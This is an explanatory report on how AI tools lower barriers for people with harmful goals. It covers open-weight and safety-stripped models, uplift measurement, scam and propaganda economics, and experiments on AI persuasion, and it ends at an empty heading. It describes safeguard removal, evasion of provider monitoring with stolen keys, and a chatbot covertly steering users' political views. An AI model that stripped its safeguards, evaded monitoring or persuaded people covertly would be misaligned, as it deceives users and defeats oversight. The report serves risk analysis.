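# How AI tools could lower the barrier for individuals with harmful goals: misinformation bots, open-weight models without safeguards, scams and attacks

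## What has stopped most people who want to do harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools can help people run scams, spread false stories, break into computer systems and, in the gravest cases, prepare acts of violence. How much the tools help depends on what was holding those people back. Many people have wanted to cause harm but lacked the means. Someone with a grudge against a former employer may think for years about wrecking its computers but never try, because they can't program, don't know anyone who can, and expect the police to find them.

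A barrier is anything that stops a willing person from carrying out a harmful act. The main ones are familiar from ordinary life:

- Technical skill. Most people who would like to read a partner's private messages have no idea how to get into a locked phone.
- Labour. One person can post a few dozen fake restaurant reviews in an evening, but not ten thousand.
- Fluent and persuasive language. Clumsy grammar gives away a letter that pretends to come from a bank.
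- Specialist knowledge. A would-be forger may not know what a genuine property deed looks like.
- Materials. A pharmacist will not hand over a controlled medicine without a prescription.
- Money. Few people who want a rival followed can pay a private detective for a month.
- Access to tools and helpers that will comply. A print shop can turn away a customer who asks for fake identity cards.
- Fear of capture. A camera above the door persuades a passer-by to leave the parcel on the step.

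Money differs from the other barriers because a person who has it can get past most of them by hiring, for example, a programmer, a translator and a crowd of reviewers. People may also face several barriers at once. Someone who lacks both the skill and the materials for an act gains little from a tool that supplies only the skill, so a tool can greatly weaken one barrier without changing the number of harmful acts. If only one barrier was stopping someone, weakening it modestly may be enough to let them act.

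### The tools

A language model is an AI model that has learned from large amounts of text to write, translate and summarise. The familiar chatbots are built on language models. Developers train these models to refuse requests that the developers class as harmful. Refusals are a barrier to a person with harmful goals because they block access to help that the model could otherwise give.

The strength of that barrier depends partly on who controls the model. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can monitor use and close accounts. An open-weight model has numerical parameters, or weights, that anyone can download, run and alter. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a range of arrangements, from models that no outsider can access to models released with all their training data and code. For misuse, the most important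 distinction is between models that people can use only through a provider and models that they can download.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five properties that set open-weight models apart. More people can get them, users can customise them more freely, they run on local machines, the developer cannot take them back, and the developer can do little to monitor or moderate their use. The same properties make the models useful to researchers, small firms and anyone with confidential data.

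A safety-stripped model is an open-weight model that someone has altered, by further training or by editing the weights, so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that running and retraining the largest open-weight models still takes substantial computing power and expertise, which favours well-resourced groups. But a model only has to be altered once, because after a skilled team publishes its altered copy, ordinary users can download it without knowing how it was made.

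Running a model on a company's servers doesn't guarantee that the company can prevent misuse either. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes an activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen access keys. The activist's requests were mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners, which made them harder to pick out.

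An agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps with little human direction. A bot is an automated account or program, and it need not use AI. A misinformation bot is an automated account or site that publishes false or deceptive content while posing as a person or a news outlet. A language model can write a bot's posts, and an agent can run many bots together.

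As of late 2026, the strongest models write fluent prose in many languages, produce working software and answer expert-level questions in science and mathematics. As agents, they can work on a complicated task for hours or days while a person does little more than choose the goal and review the results.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person achieves with AI than with the other means available to them. Anthropic assesses it by speed, scale and depth. In one of its cases, which illustrates speed, a criminal crew went from a single stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. The case of the activist with the stolen keys illustrates scale, since he or she targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14. Depth is the least clearly defined of the three, but it seems to cover work that requires more knowledge than the operator has. Some operators,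 for example, left the model to find the valuable records in an unfamiliar company's systems.

These cases show what people did with AI. They do not measure what the same people could have done without it, and uplift is the difference between the two. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a simple formula for experiments:

$$U = \frac{\text{performance of people with AI}}{\text{performance of people without AI}}$$

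A ratio of 1 means the AI added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task unaided, the denominator is zero and the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability, which turns a harmless person into a possible threat and needs the closest scrutiny.

They also recommend testing the AI alone as a third condition. If the model alone does as well as the person with the model, the person was only passing on its output, and the person's skill made no difference.

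The ratio is easy to read, but it doesn't show the success rate without the tool. A tool that raises the rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 scores the same as one that raises it from 10 in 100 to 50 in 100, though the consequences are very different. The score is infinite when nobody in the unaided group succeeds, but in a group of twenty, that may mean only that the task is hard and the group was small.

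*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) documents that organisations also use the word "uplift" in conflicting ways. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, use it for any gain in human performance from access to AI. The British government's AI Safety Institute reserved it for studies of how bad actors might use AI to do real harm. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant improvement from one version of a model to the next. Uplift figures from different organisations may therefore measure different things.

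### Marginal risk

Uplift is how much a tool helps a particular person do a particular task. Marginal risk is the risk to society that a technology adds beyond what search engines, hired help and older software already make possible. Because marginal risk depends on defences as well as attackers, a tool can give a criminal real uplift but add little marginal risk if, for example, the spam filter catches the better-written email just as it caught the worse one.

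Kapoor and colleagues built a six-step framework for judging the marginal risk of open-weight models. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. The analyst then assesses the risk that exists without open-weight models and the defences already in place against it, before asking what evidence there is of added risk and how easily defenders could adapt to it. The last step is to state the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. They add that these six studies are not necessarily wrong, but could not on their own show that open-weight models had made society less safe.

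"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" finds that open models add considerable marginal risk, meaning risk beyond that of existing tools, for sexual images made without the subject's consent. Photo-editing software had long allowed such fakes, but once somebody has adapted an open image model for the purpose, people with no editing skill can make them on an ordinary laptop or phone. The paper rates the marginal risk as low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too.

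That second verdict dates from February 2024, when they knew of no malicious user who had automated the search with an open-weight model. Anthropic has since reported that an espionage group's AI workflow found more than a dozen possible unknown flaws in one month. The group used a hosted model, so the case does not settle the question about open-weight models, but it shows how quickly the evidence behind such a judgement can become outdated.

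The first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) described a broad consensus that people should judge the openness of AI models by marginal risk, meaning the risk a release adds to what is already available. A known weakness of this approach is that each release looks only slightly riskier than what came before, then becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Bengio and colleagues warn that these small increases can add up to a large one, even if each step seemed acceptable.

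### Compared with what?

Measuring AI's uplift, the extra help it gives someone who wants to do harm, requires a comparison with what that person could do without it. They would still have a search engine, library books, online forums and perhaps a relative who is good with computers. If a model gives an answer that is already in an encyclopedia, the uplift is only the time saved. Yet Vaccaro and colleagues find that reports on red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, rarely measure what a motivated person could do with ordinary web search. Testing usually ends when the harmful text appears, before anyone has checked whether a user could act on it.

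Better comparisons exist, but they take a lot of work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports an eight-week laboratory trial in which the control group could use search engines, public databases and online textbooks, while firewalls blocked every known AI tool, including AI summaries in search results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tested non-experts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics against a baseline of internet access. Researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable test teams.

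The biology trial also barred its control group from emailing, messaging or posting questions to anyone. This kept outside help from affecting the results, so the trial compares AI with a search engine but not with the other obvious alternative, asking a person for help.

In cybercrime, help from others matters a great deal. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, describe an underground economy that began selling attacks as a service long before chatbots, with ready-made scripts and customer support for buyers who could not build their own. They studied a collection of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums and chat channels and found that AI had not significantly lowered the skill barrier. Beginners got little from AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already met their needs. Chatbots are also a poor substitute for the company and status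 that drew newcomers to the forums as much as knowledge did.

The evidence on fraudsters is similar. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of an underground fraud forum, found that members often mentioned AI when discussing their tools and capabilities. Only 8 of the more than 1,000 AI events involved the late stages, in which criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money. The study concludes that its findings only partly support the common claim that AI lowers barriers to cybercrime. Forum posts are an imperfect guide to conduct, though, because criminals have little reason to post about the software they use while carrying out a fraud.

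Even an AI model that is no more skilled than a hired helper may weaken the barriers of money and fear. Helpers want payment, and they can cheat their customers, back out or talk to the police, while a model on the user's own computer does none of this.

### Three kinds of user

How an AI tool helps depends on who uses it. A novice, someone without training in the relevant field, needs depth first, because speed doesn't help a person who can't do the task at all. A skilled individual already has depth but lacks time and colleagues, so speed and scale can let one person do a team's work. An organisation, whether a state agency, a company or a criminal group, already has skill and staff. It may use AI to cut its costs or widen its reach, but it might well have gone ahead without it.

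It is not always obvious from outside which of these kinds a person belongs to. Anthropic identified two members of the espionage group mentioned above as undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. People of one kind can also use the work of another. The safety-stripped model that a novice downloads may have been made by a professional team, as Tse and colleagues stress.

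Anthropic concludes from its cases that what separates state hackers from smaller groups is "no longer sophistication but intent". There is good evidence for something like this among skilled individuals. The lone activist built custom tools, broke into political parties and media outlets, and set up a searchable database of people linked to the targeted movement, which would once have suggested a team. But the claim goes well beyond the evidence if it is applied to novices. The activist could direct several agents at once and test a new method of attack in a home-made laboratory, so was probably not a beginner, and the case doesn't show what this person could do before using AI.

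Most of the published cases concern organisations. Anthropic's report describes nine influence operations (covert efforts to shape public opinion), which involved governments, state media, commercial firms, domestic political operators and an exiled opposition movement. Hughes and colleagues found that published accounts of hacking with AI coding tools also almost always involved states or groups linked to them. They add that security companies have an incentive to present small experiments as a major trend. Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and novel, and that they are not typical misuse.

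Such cases are weak evidence about novices. Most of the people in them were not novices, so the cases cannot show that novices have become dangerous. They also cannot show that novices gain nothing from AI, because a novice who tries and fails gives investigators little to write about, and one who uses a model with its safeguards removed at home never appears in a provider's records.

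## How falling costs change which attempts are worth making

Reports of misuse show what some offenders did with AI, but they can't show why someone who had never bothered to try might start. Economists treat that as a question of costs and gains. Missing skills and missing helpers count as costs too, because a person has to make up for them with money or time. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, brought this way of thinking into the study of crime. On this view, a person commits an offence if the expected payoff, after allowing for punishment, beats what they could get legally. Leaving legal earnings aside, an attempt pays when

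$$\text{chance of success} \times \text{gain} > \text{cost of the attempt} + \text{chance of capture} \times \text{penalty}$$

A hypothetical swindler considers billing small firms for a trade directory that doesn't exist. One firm in 200 would pay $600, so the average bill would bring in $3. Looking up a firm and writing a believable bill would take $4 worth of time. The chance of being caught is 1 in 100,000 per bill, and the swindler would pay $50,000 to avoid the punishment, which adds an expected penalty of 50 cents. Each bill would lose $1.50 on average, so the swindler doesn't send any.

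Now suppose an AI tool cuts the cost of each bill to 50 cents. No more firms pay than before, but each bill now makes $2. If banks then pool their reports and the chance of being caught rises to 1 in 10,000, the expected penalty becomes $5 and the scheme loses more than it did at the start.

| Per bill | Before the tool | With the tool | With the tool and more captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
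| Cost | $4.00 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Expected penalty | $0.50 | $0.50 | $5.00 |
| Result | −$1.50 | +$2.00 | −$2.50 |

Even a free tool would add only another 50 cents to the swindler's gain per bill, whereas the expected penalty could rise by much more. The chance of being caught also grows with the number of bills sent. Over 10,000 bills, it is about 10% at the lower rate and 63% at the higher one.

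Anthropic describes a similar shift in the hacking operations it disrupted up to August 2026. AI reduced the labour and skill each campaign needed while "leaving potential payoffs largely unchanged", so targets that had not been worth the effort became worth attacking. This is the company's reading of cases it selected, and no one has checked it against the attackers' finances.

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) predicted in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* that payoffs would change too. They value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of developing it. Attackers have usually had to choose between taking a little from millions of people and putting great effort into one rich target. They have also mostly ignored software with few users. A program with 10,000 users offers a thousandth as many victims as one with 10 million, but finding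 a flaw in it is not a thousand times cheaper. Carlini and colleagues argued that language models would make small programs worth attacking and would raise the profit per victim by letting criminals tailor their demands to each one. Anthropic's account supports the prediction about small programs better than the one about tailored demands.

### Why scammers tell unlikely stories

Scammers spend some of their time and money on people who will never pay. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley showed that this strongly limits whom they pursue. He studied emails that promise strangers a share of a fortune. In one online collection, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country, although the story had long been a joke.

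The first email costs the scammer almost nothing. The expense begins when somebody replies, because the scammer then has to keep up a correspondence by hand. Herley calls a person viable if pursuing them ends in a profit. In a population of $N$ people with $M$ viable ones, the density of viable targets is $d = M/N$. Pursuing a viable person earns a net gain $G$, and pursuing anyone else loses the cost $C$. Herley treats the risk of capture as negligible, so no penalty appears. Pursuing everyone pays only if $dG$ is greater than $(1-d)C$, which means

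$$d > \frac{C}{G + C}$$

If 1% of people are viable, the gain from a success has to be more than 99 times the cost of a pursuit for pursuing everyone to be profitable. When the gain is smaller, the scammer has to choose among people using imperfect clues. Much of that selection comes from the absurd story, because nearly everyone deletes the email and those who reply are unusually trusting. A more believable email would draw more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but Herley argues that it would earn less because too many of the others would back out after hours of correspondence.

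In one of Herley's examples, the gain is nine times the cost, and the scammer can use clues to rank a viable person, meaning one who would pay, above a non-viable one 90% of the time. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy is to pursue about 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest. If only one in a hundred is viable, the figures fall to 34% and 1.3%. A tenfold drop in the share of viable people therefore cuts the number of victims about 24-fold. In the second case, most of the people who would have paid escape because finding them would cost the scammer more than it would earn.

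A fall in cost has the opposite effect. If the cost of a pursuit drops to a tenth in the one-in-a-hundred case, and the gain and the clues stay the same, the best strategy is to pursue about 80% of the viable people and 17% of everyone else. A chatbot that could handle the correspondence would cut this cost. Scammers would have less need for a ridiculous opening, and more cautious people would start to receive believable ones. Herley's model can't show whether chatbots can do the job well enough, so that has to be tested in experiments.

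### Writing posts or checking drafts

Musser (2023), in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, compared two ways of producing propaganda for social media. In the first, people write every post. If $w$ is the hourly wage and $L$ is the number of posts a person writes in an hour, each post costs $w/L$. In the second, a language model writes drafts and a person checks them. Checking is $\alpha$ times as fast as writing, running the model costs $IC$ per draft, and a share $p$ of the drafts are usable. The second method is cheaper when

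$$\left(\frac{w}{\alpha L} + IC\right)\frac{1}{p} < \frac{w}{L}$$

Because computing costs so little compared with wages, the method saves money roughly when $p > 1/\alpha$, where $p$ is the share of drafts that are usable and $\alpha$ is the number of drafts a person can check in the time it takes to write one post. If a person can check four drafts in that time, the method saves money when more than one draft in four is usable.

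Musser took wages of $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and workloads of 5 to 25 posts an hour from job advertisements and press reports about Russian operations between 2014 and 2022. He took the range for $\alpha$, 2 to 10, from studies of programmers who used AI. Across 10,000 random combinations of these values, a model had to produce usable drafts 25% of the time on average to break even, with a 95% range of 12% to 51%. With a model whose drafts were usable 75% of the time, an operation could expect to cut its writing costs by about two-thirds. That would save about $3 million over 10 million posts, but the estimates ranged from $430,000 to $9.4 million because so little is public about what propagandists earn and how fast they work.

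Musser also asked whether companies could cancel the savings by monitoring their hosted models for misuse. He assumed that the company detects the operation with probability $\lambda$ per draft and closes the account, and that each closure costs the operator $P$. He set $P$ at between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, which he thought might be generous. If the only alternative was writing by hand, the company would need a detection rate of about 4% per draft to make an operator abandon a model that was right 75% of the time.

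An open-weight model gives the operator somewhere else to go, with no account to close. Suppose that each draft costs $k$ to produce and check, whichever model writes it. If $p_1$ is the usable share from the hosted model and $p_2$ is the share from the open one, the operator stays with the hosted model only while

$$\frac{k + P\lambda}{p_1} < \frac{k}{p_2}$$

An operator has reason to stay with a hosted model only while a usable post from it, including the expected cost of closed accounts, costs less than one from an open model. When the open model is almost as good, the two costs are nearly equal even without monitoring, so a small added cost from monitoring is enough to make the operator switch. Monitoring can therefore never add more to the operator's costs than the operator would lose by switching. Musser estimated that ideal monitoring could add up to roughly $3.5 million to the cost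 of a campaign of 10 million posts if no open model existed, but less than $250,000 if the open model was 90% as good as the hosted one.

Small operators had less reason to switch from hosted models to open ones. When monitoring caught one draft in a thousand on a hosted model, spending $600 to adapt an equally good open model paid off only for campaigns of more than about 130,000 posts. Monitoring therefore hindered lone users more than large propaganda offices. That difference has probably shrunk, because a lone user can now download a model that someone else has already adapted. Stolen access keys also weaken monitoring, because the keys' owner gets the bill for the computing and, when an account is closed, the thief needs only another stolen key.

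### What has become cheaper since 2023

Musser's dollar figures are now out of date. The most powerful model he priced was GPT-4, which cost $60 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) that it wrote. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.4 at $2.50 per million tokens that it reads, and a smaller version at 75 cents. Comparing prices for reading and writing is rough, but prices have clearly fallen.

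Cheaper tokens barely change Musser's result. At the midpoints of his ranges, a handwritten post costs about 36 cents. An AI draft checked by a person costs about 9 cents if three in four drafts are usable, and little more than 1 cent of that is for computing. Even if the model were free, 8 cents of wages would remain. The large saving now comes from removing the human check. Musser thought most operators in 2023 would still need it, except those who only wanted to distract people and hardly needed good posts. Models that write fluently and agents that can work for hours have weakened that assumption.

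Zhang and colleagues describe other costs that have fallen. Engineers have compressed capable open-weight models enough to run them on consumer computers, and users can adapt these models with cheap further training. The same system can research a target and write a message to suit, so fraudsters face less of a trade-off between reaching many people and tailoring each message. Defenders still pay for monitoring, staff training and repairing damage.

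Zhang and colleagues call the attacker's expense per message negligible, but a message is only one part of a fraud. Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2016) that the cost of an attack also includes finding suitable victims and turning access into money. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords need go-betweens to move the money out of reach, and each go-between can be used for only one or two transfers. The supply of go-betweens therefore limits these thefts more than the supply of passwords does, and a tool that steals passwords faster doesn't relieve that shortage. In Anthropic's cases, too, people still did much of the work of choosing targets and making money from what the AI had found.

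### What the sums leave out

Cheaper writing doesn't create more readers. Most of the influence content Anthropic found drew little or no response from real people, and a lower price per post would not have changed that. Musser counted only the cost of producing posts and noted that maintaining a network of fake accounts may cost more than filling it with text, so cutting writing costs by two-thirds may save only a small part of the whole budget. Propagandists also don't always choose the cheapest method. Musser points out that Russian operations made little use of faked video for years after the technology became available.

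Attackers also compete with each other. Herley worked out the best strategy for a scammer with no rivals, and warned that rivals would leave fewer victims to find. If AI lowers costs for all scammers, more of them will chase the same people, many of whom will have already lost their savings or become suspicious. The success rate will then fall until the least efficient scammers give up. The public could face many more attempts while the average scammer earns no more than before.

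The averages also leave out the risk of going broke. Herley describes a scammer who starts with $10,000, pays $20 per attempt and finds about one victim per 1,000 attempts. Even if the scheme is very profitable in the long run, that scammer has about a 60% chance of running out of money before the first success. At 20 cents per attempt, the same $10,000 would pay for 50,000 attempts, and total failure would be almost impossible. Lower costs may therefore matter most to individuals with little money, who could not have afforded a long run of failures before.

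Defenders react as well. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* proposes wasting scammers' time with plausible targets who never pay. This harms scammers less when a machine writes their messages, though defenders can automate their replies too. *Network Reciprocity Shapes Evolutionary Cybersecurity Dynamics* (2026) rearranges the basic condition to show how good a defence must be. Attacks stop being profitable once the chance of blocking them exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the attacker's cost to the benefit. If an attack costs half of what it could bring in, defenders have to block more than half of all attacks. If it costs a hundredth, they have to block more than 99%.

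Besides blocking attacks, defenders may be able to deter them by finding and repairing flaws faster. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), defenders invest first and an attacker then decides how hard to search for flaws. The attacker gives up when the rate at which defenders find flaws, multiplied by the rate at which they repair them, reaches a certain threshold. Halving the attacker's costs doubles the threshold, but defenders can meet it by doubling either rate. In *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), by contrast, the more defenders spend on AI, the more an attacker gains from spending on AI too, because there is more defence to wear down. These results come from mathematical models, and which one best describes real contests depends on quantities that nobody has measured well.

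The condition fits worst for attackers who don't want money. Carlini and colleagues set aside attacks motivated by curiosity or political conviction, or meant to disrupt a service. Any dollar value put on revenge would be a guess. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley observes that such attackers have often achieved their goal once they gain access. The difficulty of turning access into money protects many people from thieves, but it doesn't protect them from someone who wants to humiliate them.

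Cost still matters to attackers who aren't seeking profit, because it limits what they can try. The French-speaking activist in Anthropic's report was not motivated by profit, but could hardly have paid a team to attack 42 organisations. Heavier penalties won't deter someone who also doesn't care about being caught, so defenders can only make the attempt more expensive or more likely to fail.

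## How persuasive AI is, and what a lone user gains from it

Changing a stranger's mind takes skill, so political campaigns and charities pay people who are good at it. Someone who wants to spread a false story may lack that skill. If an AI model can produce arguments as persuasive as a professional's, that person no longer has to learn the skill or hire someone who has it.

Most experiments on this question work the same way. Researchers pay people to rate how far they agree with a political statement, discuss it in writing with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and then rate it again. A control group does something unrelated, and the difference between the groups' final ratings is the persuasive effect. An effect of 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100 means that the average rating moved by 10 points, not that one person in ten switched sides.

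### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with professional and competitive persuaders. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether they were writing to a person or a machine. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers, the best performers from a tournament with 1,154 entrants, canvassers from a fundraising firm, and 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

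| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. Their persuasive effect rose by about 1 point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by 4 points. The debaters had typically written 54 words in a minute and a half, while the AI produced 294 words in under a second. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

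Chatbots now also persuade people more than campaign adverts do, at least when people have to pay attention to both. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found older models about as persuasive as real adverts. In experiments with 19,145 people, *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models did better. Chatbots raised the share who supported cheaper college tuition for illegal immigrants by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a short video of a human advocate.

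Views of famous politicians are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a study in *Nature* by Hause Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Support for the candidate the model argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. That is more than an average political advert achieves, but a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs shifted opinion by 10 points or more.

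### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, is the largest study of what makes AI persuasive. It tested 19 models on 707 political issues and collected 76,977 responses from British adults. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) had found no clear advantage for interaction over a generic message, so the benefit of conversation may depend on the model and on how the conversation runs.

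Bigger models were more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points with each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Later training made more difference. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a separate model to predict which draft reply would persuade the reader most. Using it to choose replies raised the persuasive effect of open-weight models by 2.3 points, but that of commercial ones by only about 0.6. With its help, an open-weight model small enough for a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A propagandist therefore doesn't need the largest model, although someone first has to train the model that chooses the replies.

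Personalisation added 0.4 points on average and never more than 1, much less than many people had feared. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) had also found that messages tailored by GPT-4 had no statistically significant persuasive advantage over untailored ones. But the 2025 experiments gave the models only demographic facts, political leanings and people's own short explanations of their views. A former partner or a colleague knows far more than that, and these studies don't show what a model could do with such knowledge.

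The best predictor of success was the amount of factual argument. Models told to argue from facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim went with a further 0.3 points. The contest with the debaters fits this pattern, since the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when the researchers slowed it down.

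In 2026, however, Chen and colleagues found that asking for facts made Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok somewhat more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 percentage points to 11. Across 4,790 conversations, using more sources and numbers had no clear relationship with how much people's views changed. The slowed-down AI's messages contained fewer facts, but they also became shorter and slower, so that result can't isolate the effect of facts. Including more claims probably makes many models more persuasive, but not all.

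### Whether the claims were true

For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims with an AI system whose ratings agreed well with professional fact-checkers' ratings. The system rated 81% of the claims as accurate. The most persuasive set-ups produced less accurate claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to argue from facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot combining everything that worked would shift opinion by about 16 points, or 26 among people who started out opposed, and that roughly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

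The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make things up, its accuracy fell slightly but it did not become more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, who worked on both the *Science* and *Nature* studies, said in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. A model that tries to produce as many claims as possible may run out of true ones. In the *Nature* study, chatbots instructed to stay truthful still made errors, and Vargiu and Nai report that those supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in every country tested.

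Lying may bring a dishonest user no advantage, but it also seems to do them little harm. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and how strongly participants felt their partner had made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. But most of these experiments dealt with policy questions that have decent arguments on both sides, so they offer little evidence of how well a model could persuade people of a complete invention.

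### From opinions to actions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can make people act. The researchers asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing took more effort than agreeing with a statement in a survey, because people had to go to another website and give a name and email address. A conversation of about seven minutes with a chatbot raised the share who signed by 13 percentage points in the first experiment and 20 in the second.

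The chatbot versions that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures. Factual argument was the best method for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, though it still raised signing by 16 points. The chatbots changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and won signatures mainly from people who already did. One experiment compared only 15 set-ups and the other only 8, so they could have missed a modest link between changing opinions and winning signatures. Even so, someone may find it easier to stir up sympathisers than to convert opponents.

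A donation test gave the canvassers a chance to use their experience, since their firm had raised funds for Save the Children for seven years. Participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by 21. The petition and the donation were both small requests, so the results don't show that a chatbot could talk people into something costly, dangerous or illegal.

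The effects on opinion fade, but some of them last for months:

- Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.
- In the *Nature* study, about a third remained after a month.
- Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that a little over half remained after five weeks.
- Five to ten months after the debating contest, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect of the human persuaders was too small to detect.

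The charity experiment had no detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later. This matters less to someone who needs only one signature, payment or vote the next morning. A person who hopes to change public opinion permanently would have to keep persuading the same people.

### Finding someone who will listen

Participants in these experiments had signed up for paid research, and the researchers set up the conversations. In the *Science* study, participants could stop after two exchanges without losing their fee but averaged seven, so many seem to have been interested. Strangers who haven't joined a study are less patient.

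In 2025, Chen and colleagues spent about $200 on Meta advertisements inviting strangers to talk to a chatbot, and 55 people typed something to it. They then offered $1 to anyone who would have a conversation, and 73 of the 8,253 people who saw the offer wrote at least two messages. Each conversation cost $2.64, including those in which the person wrote only once, and about 5 cents of that was for computing. Nearly all the money went on getting people's attention, and a better model doesn't reduce that cost.

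They estimated that the chatbot costs $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for video adverts. This comparison strongly favours the chatbot, because they assumed that it keeps all of its survey effect in real life while adverts keep only 1%, the lowest figure that any of their 12 experts gave. At the experts' median figure of 14%, the adverts would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Newer chatbots are more persuasive, so their cost per persuaded voter should have fallen, but probably not by enough to match the adverts.

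In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot that 3,160 registered American voters used for their own purposes. After the first month, the chatbot spent eight weeks covertly arguing against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation allowed. Other users had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end.

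The open conversation moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Eight weeks of covert argument moved it by 1 point, which was not distinguishable from zero, though a more sensitive three-question scale did show a small effect. The covert chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was meant to influence never saw a mention. Even among those who did get the argument, the effect was only about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is much weaker than a discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

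Suspicion can also weaken open persuasion. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 participants a short warning that people can instruct chatbots to persuade and that the answers may be one-sided. The warning cut the change in opinion by about half. Knowing only that the other party is a machine seems to offer less protection, since Chen and colleagues found that their chatbot was equally persuasive whether it called itself an AI or a human. According to Nature Asia (2025), many participants in the *Nature* study still changed their views even though they knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

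### Expert help for anyone, or a laboratory effect?

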